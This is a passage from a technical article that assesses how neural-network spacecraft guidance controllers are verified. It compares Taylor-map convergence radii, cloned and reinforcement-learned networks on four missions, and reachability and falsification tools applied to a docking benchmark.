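and the Taylor series for this converges when *d* is between −500 and 500 metres. A craft that starts more than 500 metres higher than planned comes to a stop before the boundary and never reaches it, so here the radius does end where the arrivals end. On the other side, a craft that starts 600 metres lower reaches the boundary without trouble, at 14.8 metres per second, but the series no longer works. The radius is too cautious there.

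If the arrival speed is limited to 12 metres per second, any craft that starts more than 220 metres lower than planned exceeds the limit. For a start 400 metres lower, the series still converges and correctly gives an arrival speed of 13.4 metres per second, which is too fast. The radius of convergence, 500 metres, is more than twice the starting error that the craft can tolerate.

The claim that the radius is always smaller is therefore reasonable if success only means reaching the surface. It doesn't hold for the Psyche test, which also limits the speed. Origer and colleagues added that limit because even flights the network can't handle eventually hit the asteroid. Their Monte Carlo limits were larger than the radius in every case, but that result is specific to these networks and these limits. If the speed limit were lowered to 10 metres per second, the mean arrival speed would exceed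 it, while the polynomial and its radius would stay the same.

An engineer needs to check that the polynomial is accurate over the whole range of starting errors before using it to determine whether the arrivals meet the requirement.

### Errors that occur together

Origer and colleagues caution that each radius applies to a change in a single variable, with all the others at their nominal values. The Monte Carlo limits have the same restriction. For Psyche, the team reports that the network can handle an error of 3 kilometres in position, 1 metre per second in velocity or 65 kilograms in mass, but this doesn't show that it can handle all three at once. Similarly, the sideways-offset craft could recover from a bad start or a steady thruster push, but not from both.

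The figure of 65 kilograms is also hard to reconcile with the covariance. The 5 per cent range extends only about 18 kilograms either side of the nominal mass, but arrival speeds within it differ by about 7 metres per second. If the speed kept changing at that rate, a craft 65 kilograms from its nominal mass could arrive at about 23 metres per second. Yet the 65-kilogram figure appears to come from the Monte Carlo test, in which no craft arrived faster than 15 metres per second.

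The speed may level off at more extreme masses. If so, and if the test drew the masses evenly, about 2,700 of its 10,000 flights fell inside the 5 per cent range and all of them passed. The true share passing would then be close to 100 per cent, and the normal approximation would have made the reported 98 per cent too low. A plot of arrival speed against mass would show whether the speed levels off.

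The second caveat is that the polynomials have finite order, up to the eighth for the landing and the interplanetary transfer. Memory use and computing time grow quickly with each order. A complete eighth-order map in the lander's seven state variables has 6,435 coefficients for each component of the final state.

As in the earlier runaway example, the estimated radius can then be too large, and it depends on the units used for the arrival speed. For the invented craft, whose true radius is 500 metres, the eighth coefficient gives 645 metres if the speed is in metres per second and about 1,530 metres if it is in kilometres per second. This effect disappears as the order goes to infinity, but it is too large to ignore at the eighth order.

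Acciarini and colleagues therefore treat the check against the radius as necessary but not sufficient. They also compared the polynomial with direct simulations for seven orbits, and its error stayed small inside the estimated radius. Such comparisons, especially near the ends of the intended range, give better evidence than the radius alone.

### Handing over at a planet's edge

The 4.6-year interplanetary transfer shows the benefit of using a network for only part of a flight. Origer and colleagues assume that another controller takes over at the edge of the planet's sphere of influence, the region where the planet's gravity matters more than the Sun's. That edge is 924,000 kilometres from the planet.

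The network then has a much larger target. Origer and Izzo's transfer network ended one flight outside this sphere before retraining and well inside it afterwards. A network that misses by 500,000 kilometres could not reach the planet on its own, but it could still bring the craft to where the second controller takes over.

The newer network also tolerates large initial errors. Origer and colleagues estimate a radius of convergence of about 7.5 million kilometres for an offset perpendicular to the planet's orbital plane, eight times the radius of the sphere. The Monte Carlo limit was even larger. They consider errors of 3 million kilometres in position and 0.3 kilometres per second in velocity well within what a real mission would require.

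But the test counts a flight as a success as soon as the craft enters the sphere, at any speed. The engine can change the craft's velocity by only 0.1 millimetres per second every second, so a craft braking in a straight line would have to enter the sphere no faster than about 430 metres per second to stop at the planet, if we ignore gravity. A craft that cuts through the edge of the sphere at 2 kilometres per second also passes the test, but the second controller would need far more propellant to save it.

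The Psyche requirement limits the craft's speed at handover, but not where it arrives or which way it is moving. Judging by the landing site's coordinates, only about 2.4 of the mean 10.5 metres per second is towards the asteroid's centre, so most of the motion is sideways. The next controller must stop this motion and reach the site from wherever the craft crosses the 1-kilometre surface.

A full handover requirement would therefore cover position, velocity and remaining propellant together. The event map can provide all three and show how they vary together. The designer can then check whether the arrivals fall within the region where the second controller is reliable. If they don't, the designer can move the boundary, retrain the network or build a more capable second controller.

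### A stricter requirement at comet 67P

*High-order expansion of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations flows* applies the same test to a landing on comet 67P, with a tighter requirement. In at least 99 per cent of cases, the craft must reach a height of 250 metres, to within 5 metres, at no more than 0.5 metres per second. Its starting position can be off by up to 25 metres and its starting mass by up to 0.1 kilograms. As on Psyche, a small second network represents the surface at which the test ends.

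The earlier result that 99.76 per cent of arrivals were slower than 0.23 metres per second comes from evenly distributed starting errors and a fourth-order map. It is stronger than required, because 0.23 is less than half the limit of 0.5 metres per second. At most 0.24 per cent of arrivals can exceed the limit, and probably far fewer do. Because the margin is wide, this result depends less than the Psyche result on the shape of the distribution near the limit.

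The requirement is still narrow. It allows for errors in position and mass together, which the radii for Psyche did not, but not for any error in the starting velocity. An uncorrected velocity error of 1 centimetre per second would move the craft 36 metres in an hour, more than the position allowance. The network may well correct such an error, but this check doesn't test whether it does. The same paper does vary position and velocity together for a drone flying through a gate. With errors of up to half a metre and 1 metre per second, the drone passes within 10 centimetres of the gate's centre in 98.1 per cent of cases.

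The paper describes the comet result as certifying that the network meets its requirement. It later acknowledges that a fully rigorous proof remains an open problem in general, and reports that Monte Carlo simulations confirmed the accuracy of the polynomials. The method was partly meant to reduce reliance on such simulations, but they are still part of the evidence.

A possible solution is a *Taylor model*, a polynomial with a guaranteed bound on the omitted terms. Computing the bound takes more work, and Acciarini and colleagues warn that it may be too loose to be useful. For the comet landing, a fairly loose bound could be enough. If the polynomial gives an arrival speed below 0.23 metres per second, a guaranteed error of no more than 0.27 metres per second would prove that the craft stays within the limit.

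## Copying an expert or learning by trial: four missions compared

The network that Origer and colleagues checked for the Psyche landing learned to steer by copying optimal landings. Reinforcement learning can also train a network of the same size for that landing. Holt and colleagues tried both methods on the Psyche landing and three other missions: the 4.6-year interplanetary transfer, a flight from Earth to Mars, and a landing on comet 67P.

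### What the two networks had in common

On each mission, the two networks are the same size, and the spacecraft they control follow the same equations of motion and must arrive within the same limits. The tests with disturbances also apply the same random errors to both. The networks differ slightly in their activation functions. The cloned networks use sine functions, which make them much more accurate. Sine functions bring no similar benefit in reinforcement learning, so the networks trained by trial and error use a more conventional function.

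Their training differed much more. Each cloned network trained on 240,000 to 400,000 optimal trajectories, all generated backwards around a single nominal flight. The trial-and-error networks learned from their own flights, most of which were poor. They needed 634 million training samples for the 4.6-year transfer, compared with 40 million for cloning, but they needed fewer than cloning did on the other three missions.

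Holt and colleagues revised the reward several times. When they simply penalised the final errors in position and velocity, the trained craft tended to match the target's velocity without getting close to it. They therefore relaxed the velocity limit in proportion to the remaining distance. For the missions that minimise fuel, they also calculated two quick engine burns that would take the craft from its final state to the target, and added a penalty for those burns. This rewards the network for reducing the final errors even when they are already within the limits.

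The results are for the best network found with each method, so they don't show how much training runs vary. This matters for reinforcement learning because, as Gaudet and colleagues warn, it does not converge every time.

### Flights without disturbances

The first test started every network from the nominal state and added no errors. The two transfers end when the craft enters the planet's sphere of influence, so only its speed on arrival is uncertain. The Psyche flights end 1 kilometre above the asteroid's surface, and the 67P flights end on the comet's surface.

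| Mission | Limits | Optimal flight | Cloned network | Trial-and-error network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-year transfer | 500 m/s | 422 m/s | 386 m/s | 440 m/s |
| Earth–Mars | 1,000 m/s | 962 m/s | 1,501 m/s | 380 m/s |
| Psyche | 2,000 m, 25 m/s | 1,773 m, 24.5 m/s | 1,431 m, 22.7 m/s | 1,168 m, 20.9 m/s |
| 67P | 5 m, 5 cm/s | 5 m, 2.3 cm/s | 102 m, 11.9 cm/s | 5 m, 1.6 cm/s |

Two of the four cloned networks failed when started from the state that their training data surrounded. A tiny error was enough to make the 67P network fail. An uncorrected, constant push of 0.06 per cent of the engine's full thrust moves a craft 102 metres over that 15.5-hour flight, ignoring the comet's gravity and rotation.

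The cloned Earth–Mars craft reaches the boundary with 14.5 kilograms more propellant than the optimal flight, but only because it has not yet braked enough. Ignoring Mars's gravity, its half-newton engine would need about 22 days and 1.4 million kilometres to remove the remaining speed, but the craft is only 577,000 kilometres from the planet.

The trial-and-error craft has burned 23.2 kilograms more than the optimal one at the same boundary, but has much less speed left to lose. If both remove their remaining speed with the same engine, they use about 401 and 396 kilograms in total, respectively, a difference of roughly 1 per cent.

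At Psyche, the network trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) used more propellant than the cloned network. By the 1-kilometre surface, the optimal flight had burned 13.9 kilograms, the cloned network 14.6 and the trial-and-error network 18.9. The trial-and-error network arrives more slowly, so it would need less propellant for the rest of the descent, but the whole landing would still take about 14 per cent more than the optimal one. Holt and colleagues list a loss of only 1.48 per cent in their results table because they divide the extra propellant by the mass of the craft. On the 4.6-year transfer, the cloned network arrives 5 days later than the optimal flight and the trial-and-error network about 15 days later.

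### A shorter route to the comet

On comet 67P, the network trained by trial and error outperformed the expert. Seen from the rotating comet, the expert's trajectory makes one and a half turns and takes 15.7 hours, while the network's makes half a turn and takes 11.6 hours. The network also uses 16 per cent less propellant, about 180 grams instead of 215. Holt and colleagues then used the solver to complete the last 5 metres to the target, and the combined trajectory was still better than the expert's.

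The expert's trajectory was only locally optimal, and even that was hard to find because it had to avoid the comet's surface. The cloned network's examples all lay around this trajectory and did not include the shorter route. Noise in its commands made the trial-and-error network try different routes, and the reward favoured those that used less propellant.

At Psyche, the same freedom probably led to a worse route. The network took a more direct path and reached the 1-kilometre surface in 36 minutes instead of 47, but Holt and colleagues suspect this is a local optimum too. They suggest using routes found by reinforcement learning as first guesses for a solver, which can improve a poor route or confirm a good one.

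### Two hundred flights with each kind of error

The disturbed tests gave each network 200 flights with each of four kinds of error:

| Mission | Starting error | Missed thrust | Estimate error | Thrust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-year transfer | 500,000 km, 250 m/s | 7 days | 50,000 km, 25 m/s | 10% |
| Earth–Mars | 100,000 km, 50 m/s | 7 days | 10,000 km, 5 m/s | 10% |
| Psyche | 165 m, 8.5 m/s, 10% of mass | 1 minute | 25 m, 1 m/s | 5% |
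| 67P | 4.5 km, 0.5 m/s, 5% of mass | 5 minutes | 5 m, 0.1 m/s | 5% |

The position and velocity errors are the largest allowed along each axis. Estimate and thrust errors change every 28 days on the transfers, every minute at Psyche and every five minutes at 67P. The engine has a 1 in 365 chance of cutting out each day on the transfers, 1 in 15 every 15 seconds at Psyche and 1 in 90 every minute at 67P. Except in the test of starting errors, the craft holds each command for a fixed time, from 15 seconds at Psyche to a day on the transfers.

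These are the shares of flights that met both the position and the velocity limit:

| Mission | Method | Starting error | Missed thrust | Estimate error | Thrust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6-year transfer | Cloning | 100% | 98.5% | 98% | 84.5% |
| | Trial and error | 100% | 93% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Earth–Mars | Cloning | 4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| | Trial and error | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 87% |
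| Psyche | Cloning | 22% | 64.5% | 82% | 0% |
| | Trial and error | 100% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 67P | Cloning | 100% | 19% | 0% | 100% |
| | Trial and error | 100% | 96% | 74.5% | 100% |

Reinforcement learning did better in 12 of the 16 tests and equally well in three. Cloning did better only in the test with missed thrust on the 4.6-year transfer, where it had 3 failures and reinforcement learning had 14.

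Some of the landing figures are hard to reconcile. The cloned 67P network misses by 102 metres with no disturbance, yet every flight with a starting error or a thrust error counts as a success. Holt and colleagues may have judged the disturbed flights differently. At Psyche, a missed minute of full thrust changes the craft's velocity by about 14 metres per second, while a 5 per cent thrust error over the same minute changes it by at most 0.7. Yet the cloned network succeeds in most flights with missed minutes and in none with thrust errors. The starting position errors for the two landings also look swapped, since the craft that starts 180 kilometres from Psyche's centre has a smaller error than the one that starts 9 kilometres from 67P's. The advantage of reinforcement learning doesn't depend on these figures, but an engineer shouldn't use them to set flight limits.

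### Why the cloned networks fail first

The Earth–Mars success rates make the cloned network look more sensitive to disturbances than it is, because it arrives too fast even in undisturbed flights. Its position results are more informative. It reaches Mars's sphere of influence in every flight with estimate errors and in 69.5 per cent of those with missed thrust, but in only 20.5 per cent with starting errors and 0.5 per cent with thrust errors.

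Holt and colleagues attribute the cloned network's weaker performance to the target's motion. Every trajectory it was trained on ends where Mars will be on one particular day, so it has no examples of meeting the planet elsewhere. Mars moves at about 26 kilometres per second, so if the craft reaches that point a day late, the planet is 2.2 million kilometres further on. In reinforcement learning, the craft could arrive at any time before the deadline, so the training included many meeting points. The 4.6-year transfer supports this explanation. It uses a frame that turns with the target, so the target stands still, and there the cloned network did nearly as well as the one trained by reinforcement learning.

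The landings also use rotating frames, so their results need another explanation. At 67P, estimate errors pushed the cloned flights out of the training bundle. These errors were large, since the position error can be as large as the 5-metre limit and the velocity error twice the 5-centimetre-per-second limit. The trial-and-error network still landed three-quarters of the time. The weak engine may have helped, because it can change the craft's speed by only 3 centimetres per second in five minutes. By then the estimate error has changed, so wrong corrections partly cancel.

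Another reason is that optimal flights leave little margin. The optimal craft enters Mars's sphere of influence at 962 metres per second, so a disturbance that adds 100 metres per second puts even a perfect copy over the limit. With the same disturbance, the trial-and-error craft enters at about 480 metres per second. Its training reward penalised leftover speed, and it gained this margin by burning extra propellant.

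### The method or the data

Holt and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning performs better outside the training distribution. This is overstated for starting errors, because the training included random starts. It is more justified for missed thrust and estimate errors, which the training did not include, although noise in the commands had pushed the craft off course in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design of Interplanetary Missions* (2020) goes further by training an Earth–Mars network with state errors, navigation errors and missed thrust.

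The comparison also does not show how much of the advantage comes from the method, because the trial-and-error networks were trained to recover from mistakes while the cloned ones saw only optimal flights close to one route. Training the cloned network on the expert's commands at the states the other network visited would separate the effect of the method from that of the training data.

Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, provide some evidence that variety in training matters more than the choice between copying and trial. They used reinforcement learning to train controllers to hold a re-entry vehicle at the correct angles while it falls from 93 to 10 kilometres and slows from 7.4 kilometres per second to about 150 metres per second. Their best learned controller did better than an industry-standard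 one under nominal conditions, but trial and error in an unchanging simulator did not teach it to generalise well enough beyond the conditions of its training.

Cloning sometimes does better than reinforcement learning. *Action Chunking with Transformers for Image-Based Spacecraft Guidance and Control* (2025) describes a network that steers from camera images and copies an expert which itself learned by reinforcement learning. The network's trajectories were smoother and more consistent than those of a reinforcement-learning baseline trained on 40 million interactions, but smoother trajectories do not show that it can cope with states beyond the training region.

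Cloned guidance networks could also benefit from more training trajectories near the limit of what the engine can reach, a region that ordinary sampling may barely cover. Zhang and colleagues generate many such trajectories for networks that predict fuel use and flight time.

### Training in a simulator that changes

Under *dynamics randomisation*, the simulator draws new physical properties before each training flight, such as the craft's mass or the strength of its engine, and does not pass them to the network. If *c* stands for one set of properties and *J(c)* for the average reward under it, training tries to maximise

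*the average of J(c) over all c*

A plain feed-forward network can't determine *c* from a single state, so it has to output commands that work tolerably well for every possible value.

To allow for an engine that may be up to 10 per cent weak, the lunar lander from the earlier braking example must open its throttle at about 556 metres instead of 500, one second earlier. If the engine turns out to be sound, the lander can brake at 90 per cent throttle, which takes about 3 per cent more propellant for the burn. Starting early prevents a crash if the engine is 10 per cent weak, but if it is 15 per cent weak, the lander still hits the ground at about 16 metres per second. Randomisation has widened the region in which the controller is reliable, but the controller still fails just as abruptly outside it.

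Training on average reward can also leave rare failures uncorrected, because a network that crashes under one set of properties in a thousand loses very little average reward. Besides drawing conditions evenly, Fabisch and colleagues tried schedules that choose what to train on next, such as the hardest conditions first. Their hybrid controllers use a network to adjust the commands of a conventional controller. With randomised training, these hybrids held the angle of attack better than the conventional controller alone and coped better with changes in mass, mass distribution and flap speed. These results apply within an envelope that the team had fixed in advance.

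### A Mars lander trained by trial and error

Gaudet and colleagues used mild randomisation for their simulated Mars lander, a 2,000-kilogram craft with four engines. Before each of 300,000 training flights, they changed its mass by up to 5 per cent and gravity by up to 2 per cent, and altered how its mass was distributed. Flights began 2,300 to 2,400 metres up, within an area of 4 square kilometres, at descent speeds of 70 to 90 metres per second.

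They then tested the network on 10,000 flights from the same ranges, again varying the mass by 5 per cent. They added a steady push of up to 100 newtons and random gusts of similar size. They estimated that a Martian wind of 100 metres per second would push the lander with 162 newtons. A landing counted as good if it was within 5 metres of the site and slower than 2 metres per second. The average vertical speed at touchdown was 0.93 metres per second and the highest was 1.32. The average miss was under half a metre in each direction, but the worst sideways miss was 5.2 metres, so at least one flight failed.

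The same network also landed from outside its training region. Gaudet and colleagues widened the starting area to 9 and then 12 square kilometres and flew 20,000 more landings, with similar accuracy. For the larger area, they had to raise the starting height to about 3,000 metres. Average propellant use rose from 291 kilograms to 308 for the 9-square-kilometre area and 340 for the 12-square-kilometre area.

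The cloned lunar landers of Sánchez-Sánchez and Izzo failed often when they started that much higher. The Mars network's inputs probably explain much of the difference. It receives the lander's height, time to go, orientation, turn rate, and the difference between its velocity and a target velocity, but not its horizontal position. A formula points the target velocity towards the site and caps it at the starting speed. A lander that starts further away therefore produces much the same inputs for longer, whereas the cloned craft fall faster the higher they start.

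This steady approach uses extra propellant. From one starting state, the network used 290 kilograms, while an optimal-control solver that ignored the craft's rotation found a path needing 250. Gaudet and colleagues attribute the gap to the target-velocity formula, so it does not measure how much propellant randomisation adds.

### Good averages and bad outliers

Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro (2019) used far larger changes in *Adaptive Guidance and Integrated Navigation with Reinforcement Meta-Learning*. In one Mars experiment, half of all flights had an engine fault that cut either the sideways thrust in one direction by a factor of 2.5 or the vertical thrust by a factor of 1.5. In another, the position and velocity readings were wrong by up to 10 per cent.

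They compared ordinary networks with *recurrent* ones, which carry a memory from step to step and can therefore react when the engine responds too weakly. During training, the recurrent networks learned to connect events over 1, 20 or 60 steps of 0.2 seconds. Each controller flew 10,000 tests per experiment:

| Controller | Mean touchdown speed, engine fault | Worst, engine fault | Worst, wrong readings |
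|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional guidance formula | 19.5 m/s | 63.1 m/s | 20.1 m/s |
| Ordinary network | 1.00 m/s | 4.76 m/s | 1.48 m/s |
| Recurrent, 1 step | 0.96 m/s | 42.9 m/s | 22.4 m/s |
| Recurrent, 20 steps | 0.98 m/s | 1.15 m/s | 22.3 m/s |
| Recurrent, 60 steps | 1.00 m/s | 1.16 m/s | 1.69 m/s |

With the engine fault, all four networks touch down at about 1 metre per second on average, and the one with the lowest average speed has by far the worst crash. The 20-step network handles the fault best but crashes when its sensor readings are wrong. Gaudet and colleagues suspect that it treats the sensor error as an outside force and steers against it, which the ordinary network can't do because it has no memory.

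Memory doesn't always help. On an asteroid whose mass could vary tenfold and whose rotation was unknown, the ordinary network landed at 5.1 centimetres per second in its worst case, and the 60-step network landed at 7.9.

The comparison also depends on how severe the fault is. The ordinary and recurrent networks performed alike when the fault only halved the sideways thrust, and differed only after Gaudet and colleagues made the fault worse. They trained a separate network for each problem and tested it on the same range of faults and errors it was trained on. To find where the 20-step network stops being reliable, they would have to cut the thrust by a factor of 3 or 4 without retraining the network, and also test it with an engine fault and wrong readings in the same flight.

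## A docking network: proving safety and searching for failures

Engineers have two alternatives to random test flights. They can try to prove that the controller is safe from every starting state in a region, or have a program search the region for a starting state that makes the controller fail. Researchers often try their proof programs on a small docking problem.

In this problem, a 12-kilogram spacecraft called the deputy approaches another, the chief, which coasts along its orbit. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes three docking tasks that a research programme set up for reinforcement learning, and the problem uses the simplest, in which both craft stay in one plane. Ravaioli and colleagues published it in 2022, and ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for proof programs, has adopted it with its own network.

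### A speed limit that tightens with distance

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give the equations of motion. Let *x* and *y* be the deputy's position relative to the chief, with *x* pointing away from the Earth and *y* along the orbit. The velocities are *vx* and *vy*, and the thrusters push with forces *Fx* and *Fy*. Then

*dvx/dt = 3n²x + 2n·vy + Fx/m*

*dvy/dt = −2n·vx + Fy/m*

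Here *m* is the deputy's mass and *n* is 0.001027 radians per second, the rate at which the chief circles the Earth. The terms with *n* come from the orbit and are weak at this range. At 100 metres, the first one accelerates the deputy by 0.0003 metres per second squared.

The deputy must always obey this speed limit, in metres per second:

*√(vx² + vy²) ≤ 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²)*

The speed limit at the chief is 0.2 metres per second. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) explains that in the training environment, entering the docking region faster than that counts as a crash for the deputy.

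The competition's network, trained by reinforcement learning, has two hidden layers of 256 neurons (about 68,000 parameters in total) and gives a new command every second. The proof must cover 40 seconds of flight from every starting state with *x* and *y* between 70 and 106 metres and velocity along each axis between −0.28 and 0.28 metres per second.

In one corner of the starting set, the deputy starts just below the speed limit. At 70 metres on both axes, it is 99 metres from the chief and the limit is 0.4033 metres per second. At 0.28 metres per second along each axis, its speed is 0.3960, which is 7 millimetres per second below the limit. The limit falls as the deputy gets closer, so coasting towards the chief would break it after about 11 seconds, and the network has to brake before then.

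The 40 seconds also end long before docking. A deputy that starts in that corner and flies exactly at the limit is still more than 83 metres away then, and would need nearly six minutes to arrive. A complete proof would therefore not cover the last 80 metres, where the limit is tightest.

### Enclosing every flight at once

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through the flight. In general, no program can calculate the exact reachable set, so it calculates a larger one that certainly contains it. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *POLAR-Express*, describe the usual procedure:

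1. Start with a box that contains every starting state.
2. Find bounds on the network's command over the whole box.
3. Calculate where the craft could go during the next control period, for any state in the box and any command within the bounds.
4. Draw a new box around the states at the end of the period and return to step 2.

If every state in this enclosure stays within the speed limit, so does every flight. If some states exceed the limit, the result is inconclusive, because they may all be extra states that no real flight reaches.

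An invented straight-line approach shows one round by hand. Let *s* be the distance to the chief and *v* the closing speed, and round the limit to 0.2 + 0.002*s*. The network is a single neuron that brakes at

*b = 0.1(v − 0.2)*

metres per second squared and updates its command every second. The craft starts between 99 and 101 metres away, at 0.30 to 0.34 metres per second. Over this box, the braking is between 0.010 and 0.014.

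After one second, the new speed is *v − b*, which is between 0.30 − 0.014 = 0.286 and 0.34 − 0.010 = 0.330. In that second the craft covers between 0.293 and 0.335 metres, so it is between 98.665 and 100.707 metres away. At the nearer distance the speed limit is 0.397, well above the highest possible speed of 0.330.

But the lowest value combines the slowest craft with the hardest braking, and only the fastest craft brakes that hard. The real speeds lie between 0.290 and 0.326. The enclosure has widened from 0.040 to 0.044 metres per second while the real range has narrowed to 0.036. Every further round multiplies the enclosure's width by 1.1 and the real width by 0.9:

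| Time | Real speeds (m/s) | Enclosure (m/s) | Limit at the nearest enclosed distance (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.300 to 0.340 | 0.300 to 0.340 | 0.398 |
| 1 s | 0.290 to 0.326 | 0.286 to 0.330 | 0.397 |
| 10 s | 0.235 to 0.249 | 0.190 to 0.294 | 0.392 |
| 20 s | 0.212 to 0.217 | 0.080 to 0.349 | 0.386 |
| 23 s | 0.209 to 0.212 | 0.032 to 0.390 | 0.383 |
| 40 s | 0.201 to 0.202 | −0.70 to 1.11 | 0.361 |

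The proof fails at 23 seconds, although the fastest real craft is moving at 0.212 metres per second and slowing down at that point. By 40 seconds, the enclosure even includes craft that are backing away from the chief.

### Smaller boxes and better bookkeeping

A program can split the starting set and follow each piece separately. If it cuts the range of starting speeds into six equal parts, each enclosure stays below the limit for the full 40 seconds. A proof for 80 seconds needs about 260 parts, because the width doubles roughly every 7 seconds.

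The docking problem has four state variables. Dividing the range of each variable into six parts gives 1,296 boxes, while dividing each range into 260 parts would give more than 4 billion.

It takes less computation to keep track of how the command depends on the state. In the example, substituting the braking rule gives *v − b = 0.9v + 0.02*, which produces the real speeds exactly, without any splitting. A network with curved activation functions has no such simple formula, so some programs track the dependence with Taylor models, the polynomials with guaranteed error bounds suggested for the comet landing.

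Those bounds can still widen. Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute some of this to the wrapping effect, which comes from repeatedly drawing boxes around shapes that don't fill them. If a square turns by 45 degrees, the upright square around it is 1.41 times as wide. If that larger square is then turned and enclosed in the same way, and so on for ten turns in total, the final enclosure is 32 times as wide as the original square, which has only rotated.

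### Which programs could prove it

Sasaki and colleagues report the 2026 results for four programs, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Only CORA and JuliaReach list a result for docking, and neither could prove the full problem. The table also includes an earlier competition, which Manzanas Lopez (2022) reports, and a variant that Wang, Zhou and colleagues used to compare programs:

| Problem | Starting *x* and *y* | Starting *vx* and *vy* | Program | Result | Time |
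|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 competition | 70 to 106 m | −0.28 to 0.28 m/s | CORA | Undecided | 95 s |
| | 70 to 106 m | −0.28 to 0.28 m/s | JuliaReach | Undecided | 7.5 s |
| | 70 to 106 m | −0.14 to 0.14 m/s | JuliaReach | Proved | 7 s |
| 2022 competition | 87 to 89 m | −0.01 to 0.01 m/s | JuliaReach | Proved | 1 s |
| 2023 variant | 24 to 26 m | −0.1378 m/s | CORA | Proved | 33.5 s |
| | 24 to 26 m | −0.1378 m/s | JuliaReach | Proved | 37.3 s |
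| | 24 to 26 m | −0.1378 m/s | POLAR-Express | Proved | 45.5 s |
| | 24 to 26 m | −0.1378 m/s | NNV | Undecided | 74 s |
| | 24 to 26 m | −0.1378 m/s | α,β-CROWN with Flow* | Undecided | 3,120 s |
| | 24 to 26 m | −0.1378 m/s | Verisig 2.0 | Undecided | 3,331 s |

The variant uses a smaller network, with two layers of 64 neurons, and a single starting velocity, so proofs for it do not apply to the competition's problem. How a tool tracks the possible states does not by itself explain whether it succeeded. POLAR-Express and Verisig 2.0 both track how later states depend on the starting state across the whole flight, but only POLAR-Express finished the proof. CORA and JuliaReach, which mainly bound the range of states at each step, both succeeded.

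The curved speed limit is unlikely to be the only reason the competition's docking problem remains unsolved. Sasaki and colleagues blame it because the other problems have simpler safety rules, but they also report that CORA's enclosure "explodes over time", and an enclosure that large would fail under almost any rule.

The small margin in the corner probably matters too. In the 2023 variant, the thrust along each axis can reach 1 newton. If the competition's deputy has the same thrusters, one command can change its speed by 0.083 metres per second in a second, which is 11 times the margin, so even a slightly loose bound on the command makes the proof fail there. Halving the range of each velocity increases the smallest starting margin from 0.007 to 0.205 metres per second, which may be why JuliaReach then succeeded. The halved set contains a quarter of the original volume, compared with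 about 4 millionths for the set that JuliaReach covered in 2022.

Another option is to change the controller. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the docking equations but builds a new controller for its verification study, a conventional linear controller with a neural network that adjusts its commands. A proof for that controller would not apply to the competition's network.

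### Boxes, minutes and easier networks

Other problems in the 2026 competition show how long splitting can take. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes and 58 minutes to prove that a quadrotor settles at a set height. CORA proved the same property in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each of the six uncertain variables. An engineer who had tried only JuliaReach might have given up on a safe controller.

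How a network is trained can matter more than which program checks it. In another problem, a small robot must drive around an obstacle to a goal. One network was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and a second was trained on sets of states so that its commands would change little across each set. CORA needed 412 seconds to prove the first network safe and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for the first and 25 for the second, and JuliaReach proved only the second safe.

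Extending a 40-second proof to a complete docking takes more than running the program for longer. One approach is to find a set of states, all within the speed limit, that includes every starting state and that the craft never leaves. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) explains that this is difficult for a docking network because the craft often spirals towards the chief, and such irregular paths do not fit inside a simple set. The paper therefore uses learned certificates, which are related to the Lyapunov functions from the quadcopter work.

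Before attempting any proofs, the same paper tested networks of several sizes on 4,000 random flights each, all starting at rest and within 10 metres of the chief on each axis. Even small networks learned to dock reliably, but staying safe was harder, and large networks still did not do it reliably. A network can dock every time and still break the speed limit on the way, so tests have to count docking and safety separately. Because the network may actually be unsafe, it is also risky to assume that a proof is undecided only because the proof program is weak.

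### Searching for the worst flight

*Falsification* means looking for one flight that breaks the rule. The program scores each simulated flight by its smallest margin below the speed limit:

*ρ = the smallest value of (limit − speed) during the flight*

A negative score *ρ* means failure. An optimiser makes small changes to the starting state, keeps those that lower *ρ*, and stops when *ρ* is negative or time runs out. Ordinary random sampling does not use earlier scores, even those close to failure, to choose the next start.

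The scores could help a lot in the docking problem. Only about one in 100,000 uniformly random starts is within 0.02 metres per second of the speed limit, but an optimiser can follow the falling margin towards those starts, probably within a few dozen flights.

The optimiser can also get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a worse flight exists elsewhere. The patchy failures of Solari's Mars network would be hard to find this way, because the scores of good landings may not show that a small pocket of crashes is nearby. Starting the optimiser from many different places reduces this risk.

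A good guess at the starting state is sometimes enough to find a failure. The competition includes a simple airplane model whose network must keep the sideways position and three angles within 1 unit of zero for 2 seconds. Six of its twelve state variables can start anywhere between 0 and 1. JuliaReach started all six at 1, and the airplane exceeded the limits within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. Finding and confirming the failure took 1.9 seconds of computing. CORA and CROWN-Reach also found failures, in 6.8 and 6.1 seconds. The problem is easy, however, because the angles can start exactly at their limits.

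### An adversary that acts throughout the flight

A failure may depend on what happens during the flight as well as on how the flight starts. In another problem from the competition, a network advises a pilot how to avoid a second aircraft. The pilot is descending towards the other aircraft, which is 129 to 133 feet below, and must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds. Every second, the network advises the pilot to climb, descend or do neither, and the pilot can usually choose from three accelerations.

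The entrants tested two kinds of pilot. One always chooses the middle acceleration, and the other always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closer together. These are CORA's results:

| Initial descent speed | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 ft/s | Safe | Safe |
| 22.5 ft/s | Safe | Fails |
| 25.5 ft/s | Fails | Fails |
| 28.5 ft/s | Fails | Fails |

CORA took less than a quarter of a second per case. At 22.5 feet per second, the network is safe with the average pilot but fails with the hostile one, so it would have passed a test that used only average behaviour.

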